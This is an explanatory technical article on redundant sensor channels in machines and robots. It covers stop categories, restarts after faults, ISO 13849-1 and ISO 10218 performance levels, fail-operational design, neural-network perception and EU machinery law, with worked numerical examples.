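Using sensors that work on different physical principles is the most direct defence against a hostile environment. Ice in a Pitot probe, for example, does not affect an inertial sensor. But dissimilar sensors can still share a weakness, as when snow covers a car's exterior sensors. They also tend to have different abilities, so choosing very different sensors may reduce shared weaknesses but also leave fewer hazards that more than one sensor can detect.

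Separate power supplies, wiring and computers keep one electrical fault from spreading. They don't protect against a cause outside the machine, as the A330's three computers and three heating controls show. Separate computers that run the same program also share its bugs. Finally, some component must combine the channels' permissions, and a fault there defeats all of them, so it helps to keep that component simple enough to test thoroughly. For example, two switches in series are easier to check than software that chooses among six filters.

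The channels also need separate maintenance. Before flight 888T, one rinse of the aircraft let water into two of its sensors. If different people service the channels on different days, one person's mistake is less likely to reach all of them. This takes more time, and it doesn't help if everyone follows the same wrong instructions.

Training two networks on separate data also doesn't always prevent shared errors, because both datasets may lack pictures of wheelchair users or follow the same faulty labelling guide. Dividing a fixed collection between the networks also leaves each with less to learn from. New data from other places and seasons would be better, particularly if one network's data covers conditions that the other's lacks.

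Designers can also prevent a machine from operating where all of its channels are weak. In the fog example, adding a third sensor with the same weakness would reduce joint misses from about 100 in a million to about 10. Keeping the car out of fog would reduce them to about one in 100 million, but some trips would be cancelled and the car would have to detect fog reliably. Designers can also exclude only the conditions they have thought of, and a list of dangerous weather would not have included rinse water left in a sensor three days earlier.

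## What should a machine do when it loses a channel?

Even well-separated channels eventually fail, often while the machine is moving. The all-channels rule then forbids the action that needed the missing channel, but it doesn't specify what the machine should do instead. A robot arm can usually stop, but a drone that cut its motors would fall. The table lists the main responses and the conditions under which each is safe.

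| Response | What must be true |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse to start | The machine is already in a safe state, and nobody's safety depends on its moving |
| Stop at once by cutting power | Without power the machine comes to rest quickly, and nothing falls, tips over or comes loose |
| Stop under control | The motors, brakes and sensors that guide the stop still work |
| Continue with reduced speed or range | The remaining channels can detect every hazard in the reduced mode early enough for the machine to stop |
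| Continue fully on the remaining channels | The machine can tell which channel failed, the others can do the whole job, and the fault will not spread to them |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert and has enough time and information, and the machine stays safe until that person has control |

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, summarises them on its page *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and removes power once it is at rest. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on so it can hold its position.

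A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, so it suits faults in the motor control itself. But it works by cutting the power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explain that the drive then coasts to a stop, and that outside forces affect how long this takes. Suppose a robot without mechanical brakes is moving at 2 m/s and friction slows it by 0.3 m/s². After a category 0 stop, it rolls 6.7 metres. If its motors brake at 2 m/s² instead, as in a category 1 stop, it stops within one metre. Losing a camera doesn't affect the motors, so a category 1 stop is better in that case.

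Cutting the power can also create a hazard. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical industry association, gives the example of a clamp that loses force and drops its tool. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, a drive maker's guide, says that a risk evaluation of the machine must determine the stop category, and that a stop must override any start command.

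One machine can use different stop categories for different faults. In Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, a discrepancy in the emergency-stop function of a robot arm causes a category 1 stop, and other faults in that function cause a category 0 stop. This division makes sense if the discrepancy means that two button contacts disagree, because the motors can still brake normally.

A category 2 stop is riskier after a fault, because the motors could still move the machine. It is suitable only if the missing channel plays no part in keeping the machine still.

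### Why a restart needs a person

Suppose a loose camera cable has stopped a robot arm, and a technician leans in to reconnect it. If the arm resumed automatically as soon as the channel worked again, it would start moving with the technician's head beside it. A cable with an intermittent fault could also restart the arm without anyone touching the cable.

ZVEI rules out an automatic restart after a dangerous failure until someone has fixed the fault. Under Techman's manual, the user must check that no hazard remains before releasing the emergency-stop button, and must reboot the robot after a category 0 stop. Kollmorgen adds that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. A good arrangement is to have a reset clear the stop and a separate command start the movement.

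Stopping because a working sensor has detected a person is different from stopping because a channel has been lost. Techman lets users choose a manual or an automatic restart after a person is detected. An automatic restart is reasonable only if the sensor covers everywhere a person could stand. Otherwise, the machine could restart and endanger someone who has walked through a light beam and is now behind it.

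### Running on after a fault

The ZVEI paper challenges what it calls the "dogma" of stopping as quickly as possible after any fault. Factories increasingly link their machines, so one failed component can halt production elsewhere. The paper compares its alternative to a run-flat tyre, which lets a driver reach a workshop at limited speed.

ZVEI considers only safety functions with two channels, each able to perform the function alone, such as two switches in series that can each cut a motor's power. It excludes single-channel systems because a fault in the only channel leaves nothing to carry out the safety function. It also excludes systems with more than two channels, which are more common in aircraft and process plants.

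Under this scheme, a part of the control system called the decision-maker classifies each fault. It must be at least as dependable as the safety function itself. If it can establish that a random component failure has affected only one channel, the machine may continue. A design error or a common cause always requires a stop. After a tolerable fault, the manufacturer can allow one of three things:

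- **Normal operation for a limited time.** ZVEI puts the maximum at one week for current systems. The design must have been safer than required to begin with, and it must score at least 65 points on the common-cause checklist in the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1. The machine stops when the time runs out or a second fault appears, and it may not use another such period until someone has repaired it.
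- **Unlimited operation with extra precautions.** These might include barriers, trained staff or protective equipment. The operator must promptly acknowledge the warning, or the machine stops.
- **Unlimited operation with extra safety functions.** The machine might make its dangerous movements only at creep speed, provided that it still reaches the required level of safety.

Suppose each channel develops two dangerous faults per million hours. The chance that the second channel fails during a given week is about 0.0003. But if 5% of faults have a shared cause, the chance that the first fault also affects the second channel is 0.05, about 150 times higher. Classifying the fault correctly therefore matters much more than whether the time limit is a day or a week. ZVEI likewise warns against extending the limit based on random failures alone.

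The argument suits switches and relays, which work almost perfectly until they break. Cameras and scanners can miss hazards even when working properly. If two channels each independently miss 1% of hazards, the miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100 as soon as one channel is lost. A time limit reduces the number of hazards the machine meets while running on one channel, but not the chance of missing each one.

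The second part of the white paper, *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (Bauder, Bömer and colleagues, 2022), defines the conditions more precisely. A fault is tolerable only if the machine can locate it in a single channel without doubt and designers have prevented it from spreading later, for instance through heat. If the channels disagree and the machine cannot tell which is wrong, it must go to its safe state. The paper keeps the one-week maximum, but its software timer allows no more than 48 hours. It also recommends an immediate shutdown after any fault in the function that removes a motor's torque, because the drive's other safety functions rely on that function.

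These papers are proposals, not standards, and most of their authors work for companies that make automation or safety equipment. The second part mentions a planned third part on integration, but Pilz, one of those companies, offers only the first two on its download page, *Fault tolerance in machinery safety*.

A machine with three channels can lose one and still compare the other two. Risknowlogy's *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety*, a consultancy's article, describes a system that changes from 2oo3 to 1oo2 after a fault, so that both remaining channels must permit the action. According to the article, dangerous failure is more likely in the reduced state, so the time spent in it should be limited. With the error rates used earlier for the warehouse robot, however, this change reduces missed hazards from about 300 to 100 per million and raises needless stops from 0.1% to 4%. If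 either remaining channel could permit the action alone, the robot would miss about 2% of hazards. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how the voting changes when a channel fails.

### When stopping is dangerous

A machine that cannot safely stop at once needs a fail-operational design, which lets it continue a safety-critical task for a required time after a fault. That time may be short. A drone 60 metres up that descends at 2 m/s must keep flying safely for at least the 30 seconds it needs to land.

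A multicopter can fly without some of its channels, but it cannot stay balanced without measurements of its rotation and tilt, so it needs a second set of inertial sensors ready to take over. If it loses the camera that checks the delivery spot, it can keep the parcel and fly home. If it loses its satellite position and has no other way to measure its movement over the ground, it can still descend, but a wind of 5 m/s might carry it up to 150 metres sideways during a 30-second descent. Whether it should land at once depends on what is below.

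Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop where it is, but traffic behind may hit it if it stops in a live lane. Its designers therefore plan for a minimal risk condition, the safest condition the car can reach when it cannot complete its trip. If the cameras, steering and brakes still work, this might mean stopping on the hard shoulder. If the car can no longer locate the lane edges, its safest option may be to stop gently in its lane with the hazard lights on.

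Handing control to the driver also takes time. If a car travelling at 30 m/s gives the driver ten seconds to respond, it covers 300 metres in that time. If it then needs another 20 seconds to reach the hard shoulder and stop, the remaining sensing must work for 30 seconds in total. If that sensing fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing it during those 30 seconds is about eight in ten million. Driving on for an hour would raise the chance to about one in 10,000. Both figures assume that whatever disabled the first channel does not make the others more likely to fail.

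Handover also requires a driver who can take over safely. The pilots of Air France flight 447 were trained and at the controls, yet they did not recover the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. A car whose driver may be asleep must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged humanoid robot uses its motors to stay upright, so a category 0 stop can make it fall. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 620 joules, slightly more than the kinetic energy of a 300-kilogram cart moving at 2 m/s.

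A category 1 stop would let the robot crouch or sit down before it loses power. For those few seconds, its joints, balance sensors and controller all have to work. If a channel it needs for balance has failed and has no backup, the robot may fall even with full power, so people have to stay far enough away that it can't fall on them.

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its robotics committee on the draft.

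Carole Franklin of A3, a US automation trade association, expects the ISO standard to be published in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the process also includes a wider ISO vote and final approval. It says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means.

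Companies already use balancing robots, but existing standards don't fully cover them, as ISO explained in its proposal for the standard. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites. For now, manufacturers have to use risk assessment to decide what a balancing robot should do when it loses a channel, and borrow from the existing standards where they fit. The EU's Machinery Directive requires a risk assessment for every machine.

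### Do strict stops make people bypass safeguards?

Needless stops may lead workers to bypass a safeguard, which is a serious objection to strict refusal because bypassing is common. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. In the wood and metal industries, the estimate was 39.6%. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised.

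The figures are estimates by respondents who chose to take part, not results of inspections. An earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), combined a survey of about 1,000 experts with an investigation of about 200 machines. Later accounts differ on what its best-known figure, 37%, measures. *Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, says that people defeated about 37% of protective devices, but a DGUV press release on the study says that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines were affected. The fall from 37% to 27% therefore doesn't prove an improvement, particularly as the earlier study covered metalworking and the later one covered all sectors.

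These surveys only partly support the objection, because they didn't measure how often a missing sensor channel led to a bypass. In the 2024 survey, respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%) as the tasks for which workers defeat safeguards. Workers often need to watch the machine move during these tasks, and many machines have no safe mode for that. Only 14.9% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as doors.

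Still, DGUV also lists needless hindrance and frequent machine malfunctions among the causes of bypassing, and these do apply to unreliable channels. It adds that a bypass made for a rare task can become permanent because nobody removes it.

KAN recommends designing machines around what their users need to do. A machine that must have all its channels to run would therefore need reliable channels and a slow mode for finding faults, in which movement stops when the technician releases a button. ZVEI argues that letting machines keep running after tolerable faults would also reduce the temptation to bypass safeguards. This is plausible, but ZVEI does not test it in its paper. In the DGUV survey, 72.4% of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards, including controls that detect a bypass.

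Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Accidents had occurred at 36.8% of these companies, compared with 17.9% of the others. Tolerance may not have caused these differences, because badly designed machines could encourage both the bypassing and the tolerance. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, nevertheless considers managers the best protection until all workplaces have safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

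### A warehouse robot with a missing channel

The all-channels rule can require a different set of channels for each action. Suppose the warehouse robot needs its scanner, camera and wheel encoders to drive at 2 m/s in aisles it shares with people and forklifts. Staff keep the fenced lane to the repair bay free of forklifts and overhanging objects, so the robot may crawl there at 0.3 m/s with only its scanner and encoders.

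Slowing down greatly shortens the stopping distance. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 1.6 metres to stop from full speed but only 11 centimetres from crawling speed. But a shorter stopping distance does not help the robot avoid raised fork tines that only the missing camera could have detected, so it is not allowed to crawl through a shared aisle.

The robot in this example also has spring-loaded brakes that clamp the wheels when the power goes off. They stop it abruptly and may topple its boxes, so it uses a category 1 stop where it can.

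| Missing channel | If parked | If driving | What it may do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Does not enter a shared aisle | Category 1 stop in a shared aisle; slows to a crawl in the fenced lane | Crawl to the repair bay if already in the fenced lane; otherwise wait for a person |
| Scanner | Does not start | Category 1 stop | Move only when a person pushes it |
| Encoders | Does not start | Category 0 stop with the spring-loaded brakes | Move only when a person pushes it |
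| More than one | Does not start | Category 0 stop if the encoders are missing; otherwise category 1 | Move only when a person pushes it |
| Unknown, because two channels contradict each other | Does not start | Category 1 stop, or category 0 if the encoders are in doubt | Move only when a person pushes it |

Losing the encoders requires a different stop because the robot uses them to control its braking. Without them, it cannot measure whether it is slowing down as planned. In every case, the robot returns to normal work only after someone has repaired the channel, tested it and reset the robot.

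A robot that stops when it loses a channel can still cause a problem by where it stops. Microsoft's safety rules, *5.1 Robot Safety Basics*, require steps to ensure that industrial mobile robots do not block emergency exits, fire alarms or extinguishers. A robot's scanner could fail in front of an exit, but letting the robot drive away without it would endanger anyone hurrying towards the door. The warehouse can plan routes that avoid exits where possible, and the manufacturer can add a brake-release lever so that one person can push the robot aside.

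## How are redundant channels built into industrial and mobile robots?

A rule that the warehouse robot must stop when a channel fails protects people only if the circuits that stop it also work. ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, specifies how dependable these circuits must be and which structures can make them so. It applies separately to each safety function, such as "stop the arm when someone enters", and covers everything from the sensor through the logic to the part that cuts the power.

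### Performance levels and categories

The designer first assesses how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. These factors determine the required performance level (PL), from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). The table shows the range of average dangerous failure rates for each level, as listed by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. The last column converts the rates into years of continuous operation.

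| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The standard also sorts circuits into five categories by how they behave when something breaks. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the categories in detail.

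| Category | Usual structure | Effect of one dangerous fault | Highest possible level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | One channel | The safety function can fail | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The safety function can fail, but less often | c |
| 2 | One channel with separate test equipment | The safety function can fail until a test finds the fault | d |
| 3 | Two channels that monitor each other | The safety function still works, but undetected faults can add up | e |
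| 4 | Two channels with more thorough monitoring | The safety function still works, and undetected faults must not add up to a failure | e |

Microprocessors are generally too complex to count as well-tried components, so a computer-based channel cannot normally qualify for Category 1. In Category 2, the test equipment must check the channel at start-up and before any hazardous movement. It must also either test at least 100 times as often as the safety function is triggered, or test each time the function is triggered and stop the machine in time. If someone enters a robot's work area once an hour, the first option requires a test at least every 36 seconds.

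The usual two-channel design applies the all-channels rule in hardware, since both channels must permit movement. But Category 3 doesn't strictly require two channels. Hauke and colleagues explain that a single channel can qualify if its monitoring detects a fault and stops the machine through a separate path before anyone is in danger. Running the safety program twice on one processor generally doesn't qualify, because one hardware fault can corrupt both runs.

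The performance level also depends on each channel's reliability and its diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that its tests detect. Coverage counts as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. A channel that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average has a dangerous failure rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that rate alone would put it in level b. If its tests detect 90% of those faults and stop the machine in time, the rate of undetected dangerous faults falls to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

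For Categories 2 to 4, the designer must also score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of precautions against common-cause failures. Separating the channels' signal paths is worth 15 points, using different technologies or designs is worth 20, and protecting against contamination and electromagnetic interference is worth 25. The remaining points cover matters such as overvoltage, heat, vibration, failure analysis and training. Two identical channels can therefore score up to 80 and pass.

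The standard's simplified calculation then assumes that 2% of failures have a shared cause (the β of the beta-factor model). Two of the 30-year channels would therefore have 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ shared failures per hour before diagnostics catch any, three quarters of the upper limit for level e.

### Hardware fault tolerance

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, use safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. Performance levels b and c correspond to SIL 1, d to SIL 2 and e to SIL 3. Both standards describe a subsystem's structure by its hardware fault tolerance, the number of hardware faults the subsystem can have and still perform its safety function. A single channel has a tolerance of 0, and two channels that can each stop the machine have a tolerance of 1.

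A hardware fault tolerance of 1 is similar to Category 3 but not identical. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, by an Analog Devices engineer who sat on the ISO committee for robot safety, explains that designers can count diagnostics towards surviving a single fault under Category 3, but not towards hardware fault tolerance. A single channel with very fast monitoring might therefore meet Category 3 even though its hardware fault tolerance is 0.

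IEC 61508 doesn't require a second channel at every safety integrity level (SIL). Under its usual method, a computer-based subsystem with a hardware fault tolerance of 0, such as one with a single channel, can reach SIL 2 if at least 90% of its failures are either safe or detected. So a buyer can't tell from a "SIL 2" rating alone whether a robot controller has one channel or two.

### A person enters a robot cell

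A robot cell is a robot arm together with its tools and safeguards. As Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) explains, it need not have a fence, because scanners or light curtains can protect people instead. Suppose a laser scanner watches the floor around an arm, and a person steps into the protected area. With invented but plausible times, the stop works like this:

1. The scanner detects a leg in two successive sweeps and switches off both of its outputs, which stay on only while the area is clear. This takes 0.08 seconds.
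2. A safety controller reads the outputs through two separate inputs. It orders a stop as soon as either goes off, and checks that the other follows within a tenth of a second. The order takes 0.02 seconds.
3. The drive brakes the arm to a standstill in 0.5 seconds.
4. The controller switches off two signals to the drive. Each can independently block the pulses that make the motor turn, so the drive can no longer produce torque. Mechanical brakes hold the arm in place.

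The whole stop takes 0.6 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 96 centimetres in that time, so the protected area must extend at least that far beyond the arm's reach, with extra room for outstretched hands and measurement errors.

According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers must now specify details of each safety function, including its response time, what happens if the power fails and when the machine may restart. A manual reset must respond to a change in the button's signal rather than to a steady signal. A button that a worker has taped down sends a steady signal, so it can't reset the stop after the next person enters.

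### What happens when one output sticks

If the wire from the scanner's output A touches a live 24-volt wire, the controller receives a permanent "clear" signal on that input. If the scanner had only this output, the arm would keep moving when someone walked into the cell.

With two outputs, B still switches off and the arm stops. The controller then detects that A has stayed on for more than a tenth of a second, registers a fault, and blocks any restart until someone has repaired the wiring. Without this comparison, the arm would still stop, but it would later restart without anyone knowing that only B still worked. If B then stuck on too, nothing would stop the arm.

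Comparing the outputs reveals the fault only when someone enters the scanned area. Many scanners also test their outputs by switching each one off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the controller to react, and measuring whether the voltage drops. They test the two outputs at different moments, so they can also detect a short circuit between the wires.

Early detection matters, as with other hidden faults. If B develops two dangerous faults per million hours, its chance of failing within a day of A is about one in 20,000. If nobody enters the cell for six months and there are no test pulses, B's chance of failing in that time is about one in 114.

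The drive's two signals need similar checks. If the circuit for one sticks, the other still removes the torque, and a feedback signal causes the controller to block a restart.

None of these measures help if a pillar hides the person from the scanner. Both outputs stay on because they depend on the same laser and receiver, and only a second sensor with a different view could detect the person.

The failure rates of the parts in the chain also add up. If the scanner fails dangerously 10 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the drive 5 × 10⁻⁸, the whole function fails dangerously 16 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. That is level d, although the controller's and the drive's rates are each low enough for level e.

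### The 2025 change to the robot standard

ISO 10218-1 covers industrial robots, and ISO 10218-2 covers the cells built around them. The 2011 edition of part 1 required performance level d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1. A single fault therefore could not disable the safety function, and a robot that detected a fault had to stay in its safe state until the fault was corrected (Texas Instruments, 2022).

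The edition published in February 2025 also allows a robot to use level d or SIL 2 without the second channel if it has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*), which makes Category 2 possible.

The figure comes from tables in ISO 13849-1. According to ELE Times, a Category 2 circuit reaches it with an average of 62 years between dangerous failures and 90% diagnostic coverage. That channel alone has 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and its tests miss a tenth of them, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The table's figure is higher partly because the test equipment can fail before the channel does. A Category 3 circuit with 60% coverage, which the old edition accepted, needs at least 43 years between dangerous failures in each channel to reach the same figure. The new option can therefore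 require a lower failure rate in its one channel than some two-channel robots had in each of theirs.

The Analog Devices engineer argues that design errors are a bigger concern in complex electronics than random breakdowns, and that modern chips are more reliable and test themselves more often than the older mechanical parts. He expects the change to make robots cheaper and help new sensors reach the market. His employer sells such chips. His argument about design errors also supports requiring a second channel of a different design, which could catch errors that the failure-rate limit doesn't measure. The old rule, however, accepted a second copy of the same channel, which would probably miss those errors.

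In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview published before the standard's final text, staff at the automation company KEBA asked whether single-channel safety would now come to robotics, and then to other industries that lack their own standard and borrow from related ones. None of the accounts of the new edition gives the number of manufacturers that have taken up the single-channel option.

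The new edition also relaxes the requirements for very weak robots. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. At these limits, the arm carries about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. The hardware must impose the limits, so a stronger arm restrained by software does not qualify. A Class I robot's safety functions need only level b, which a single unmonitored channel can reach. But a weak arm can still hold a sharp tool, and Ferraro and colleagues warn that whoever builds the cell may need a higher level for the task. If the failure rates are unknown, combining a level b stop in the robot with a level c stop in its tool gives only level b for the whole function.

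For complete cells, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes a table in part 2 that gives a default level for each safety function. A protective stop, such as the one the scanner triggers, needs level d, while an emergency stop needs level c. Designers can use other levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The article calls the table informative, but IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists the annex on safety-function performance as normative, which would make it binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

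### Driverless trucks

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) limits the ISO 10218 series to workplaces that exclude the public. Vehicles such as the warehouse robot usually fall under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. That standard sets a performance level for each safety function and requires level d for detecting people. Texas Instruments (2025) gives the same level for radar sensors on mobile machines and says either Category 2 or Category 3 can achieve it.

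ISO 3691-4 also includes tests of whether the truck detects people in its path. The test objects are a cylinder 20 centimetres in diameter lying on the floor, which represents a fallen person, and an upright one 7 centimetres in diameter, which represents a leg. A scanner mounted low enough could detect both and still miss a forklift's raised tines.

### Two ways to use learned perception

A neural network that recognises people can detect things a scanner cannot, but its errors are hard to express as component failure rates. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, says that safety-related controls can use AI, although ISO 13849-1 sets no specific requirements for it. Designers have therefore tried to place networks inside structures the standard already describes.

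Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, assessed the risk from a large orchard vehicle that could crush someone. The required performance level was d around trained staff who would keep their distance, and e for commercial use around untrained people.

Bell proposed separate lidar and camera channels, each with its own processors. Simple programs on the lidar channel's microcontrollers would check for the bright reflection of a high-visibility vest or for any object inside a set space. One neural network would look for people in the lidar data, and another, built with different software, would look for them in the camera images. Both channels would report to a safety controller rated at level e, which could trigger an emergency stop.

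The controller would also use disagreements between detectors. It would stop the vehicle if a network detected a person within four metres but the vest detector did not, because the person might not be wearing a vest. Bell criticises designs that merge camera and lidar data inside one network, because they leave no independent channel for such a check.

In tests, the vest detector found everyone wearing a vest within four metres and gave no false alarms. The pollinating vehicle drove at up to 1.4 m/s, and at that speed it would reach a person four metres ahead in just under three seconds. The best camera network detected 267 people and missed 18 (about 6%). Another method, which checked whether a person was in the vehicle's path, missed 14 out of 215. Another camera network worked on the test images but performed less well in the orchard.

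Each person appears in many successive images, so a miss rate of 6% doesn't mean that the vehicle would hit 6% of the people it met. But leaves could hide someone in every image. The controller's level e rating describes how rarely the controller itself fails, not how well the networks detect people.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two identical channels. It uses cameras and two low-cost computers to detect people near a robot arm. Each computer runs its own detection and can output a safety signal. The computers also exchange heartbeat messages and measure each other's voltages. A language model helps turn the text of safety standards into formulas, but only at the design stage. Ordinary software makes the decisions while the robot runs.

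The main formula requires the distance between the person and the robot to be at least

vT + 1.5b,

where v is their maximum closing speed, T the time from taking an image to sending the stop signal, and b the robot's braking distance. In 10,000 processing cycles covering three scenes, T averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58.

The formula can give too short a distance, because a person may keep walking while the robot brakes. Suppose an arm moving at 1 m/s stops in half a second over 25 centimetres, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With T at 0.058 seconds, the formula gives 53 centimetres. But the person covers 80 centimetres during the braking, so the two need to start about 1.2 metres apart. The calculation for the robot cell avoids this error because it uses the entire stopping time. This example shows why engineers must verify the language model's output, as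 Huang and colleagues say.

They also created four kinds of fault on purpose.

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost heartbeat | 0.05 s | 40 s |
| Stalled neural-network processor | 0.002 s | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 0.04 s | 40 s |
| Sensor fault | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

When one computer restarts after a fault, the robot briefly keeps running with only the other computer guarding it. The two-second delay for a sensor fault is meant to avoid false alarms, but a person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, and the other channel would have to detect them throughout.

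Four chosen faults are too few to establish the system's diagnostic coverage. Each fault disrupted part of the system, so the tests did not cover a working network that reports an empty floor when someone is standing on it. Two computers running the same network would probably share that error. The paper does not report how often the system misses people.

Neither project reports a certified system. Bell proposed the architecture as future work, and Huang and colleagues describe theirs as a path towards level d and Category 3. Bell's design is better protected against shared errors, but Huang and colleagues built theirs and measured how it reacts to faults.

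### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to design control systems so that a fault in the hardware or logic does not create a hazardous situation. These systems must also withstand foreseeable outside influences, including malicious ones. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning, it must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

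The regulation requires a result and lets the manufacturer choose the number of channels. A recognised way to achieve that result is to follow harmonised standards, whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal. A machine that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the robot standard, includes a table that links the legal requirement for safe and reliable control systems to the standard's clauses on safety functions and stops.

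According to IBF Solutions, the EU published the references to both parts of the new robot standard on 7 September 2026 under the old directive, which remains in force for about another four and a half months.

If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving", an independent body must assess it, and the manufacturer's own declaration is not enough. It is less clear whether this rule covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, as most detection networks do.

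Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

Article 15 also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where the article applies to a robot's person detector, the instructions should give buyers some idea of how often the detector is wrong, which a performance level doesn't indicate.

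## Does a neural network that takes in several sensors need all of them?

Bell kept the camera and lidar networks of his orchard vehicle separate so that a safety controller could compare their results. Many newer robots instead send camera images, touch readings, joint positions and a written instruction into one network, which outputs the next movements. Such a network may work almost as well without one of its sensors, or fail completely when a seemingly minor one drops out. Engineers can find out by removing the inputs one at a time and watching what the robot does.

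### Several inputs are not several channels

A channel ends in a signal that can permit or forbid an action, which an input to a network cannot do by itself. Suppose the warehouse robot feeds its scanner and camera data into one network that outputs wheel speeds. The network weights the data as it learned to in training, so strong camera evidence that an aisle is clear can outweigh the scanner's detection of a leg. Under the all-channels rule, the scanner alone could have stopped the robot. The network also produces only one output, so there is no second result to check it against.

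A missing input doesn't stop the network either. The software often replaces it with zeros, and the network calculates wheel speeds as usual. An all-zero image is the same as a picture of a dark room, and zeros from a touch sensor can mean that the gripper is touching nothing. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-arm controller whose network also receives a list of ones and zeros marking which sensors are supplying data, so it can distinguish a missing touch pad from a working one that registers no contact. But the network still outputs movements when the list marks a sensor as missing.

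### Why one input comes to dominate

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error in its output. Once the error is close to zero, the weights stop changing, even if the output depends almost entirely on one input. Suppose the correct output is s, the camera supplies the value 3s and the touch sensor supplies s. The network calculates

output = w₁ × 3s + w₂ × s.

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. The output becomes correct when w₁ is 0.3 and w₂ is 0.1. The camera then contributes 90% of the output and touch 10%, although either could have produced the correct output alone. If the camera signal drops to zero, the output falls to a tenth of the correct value.

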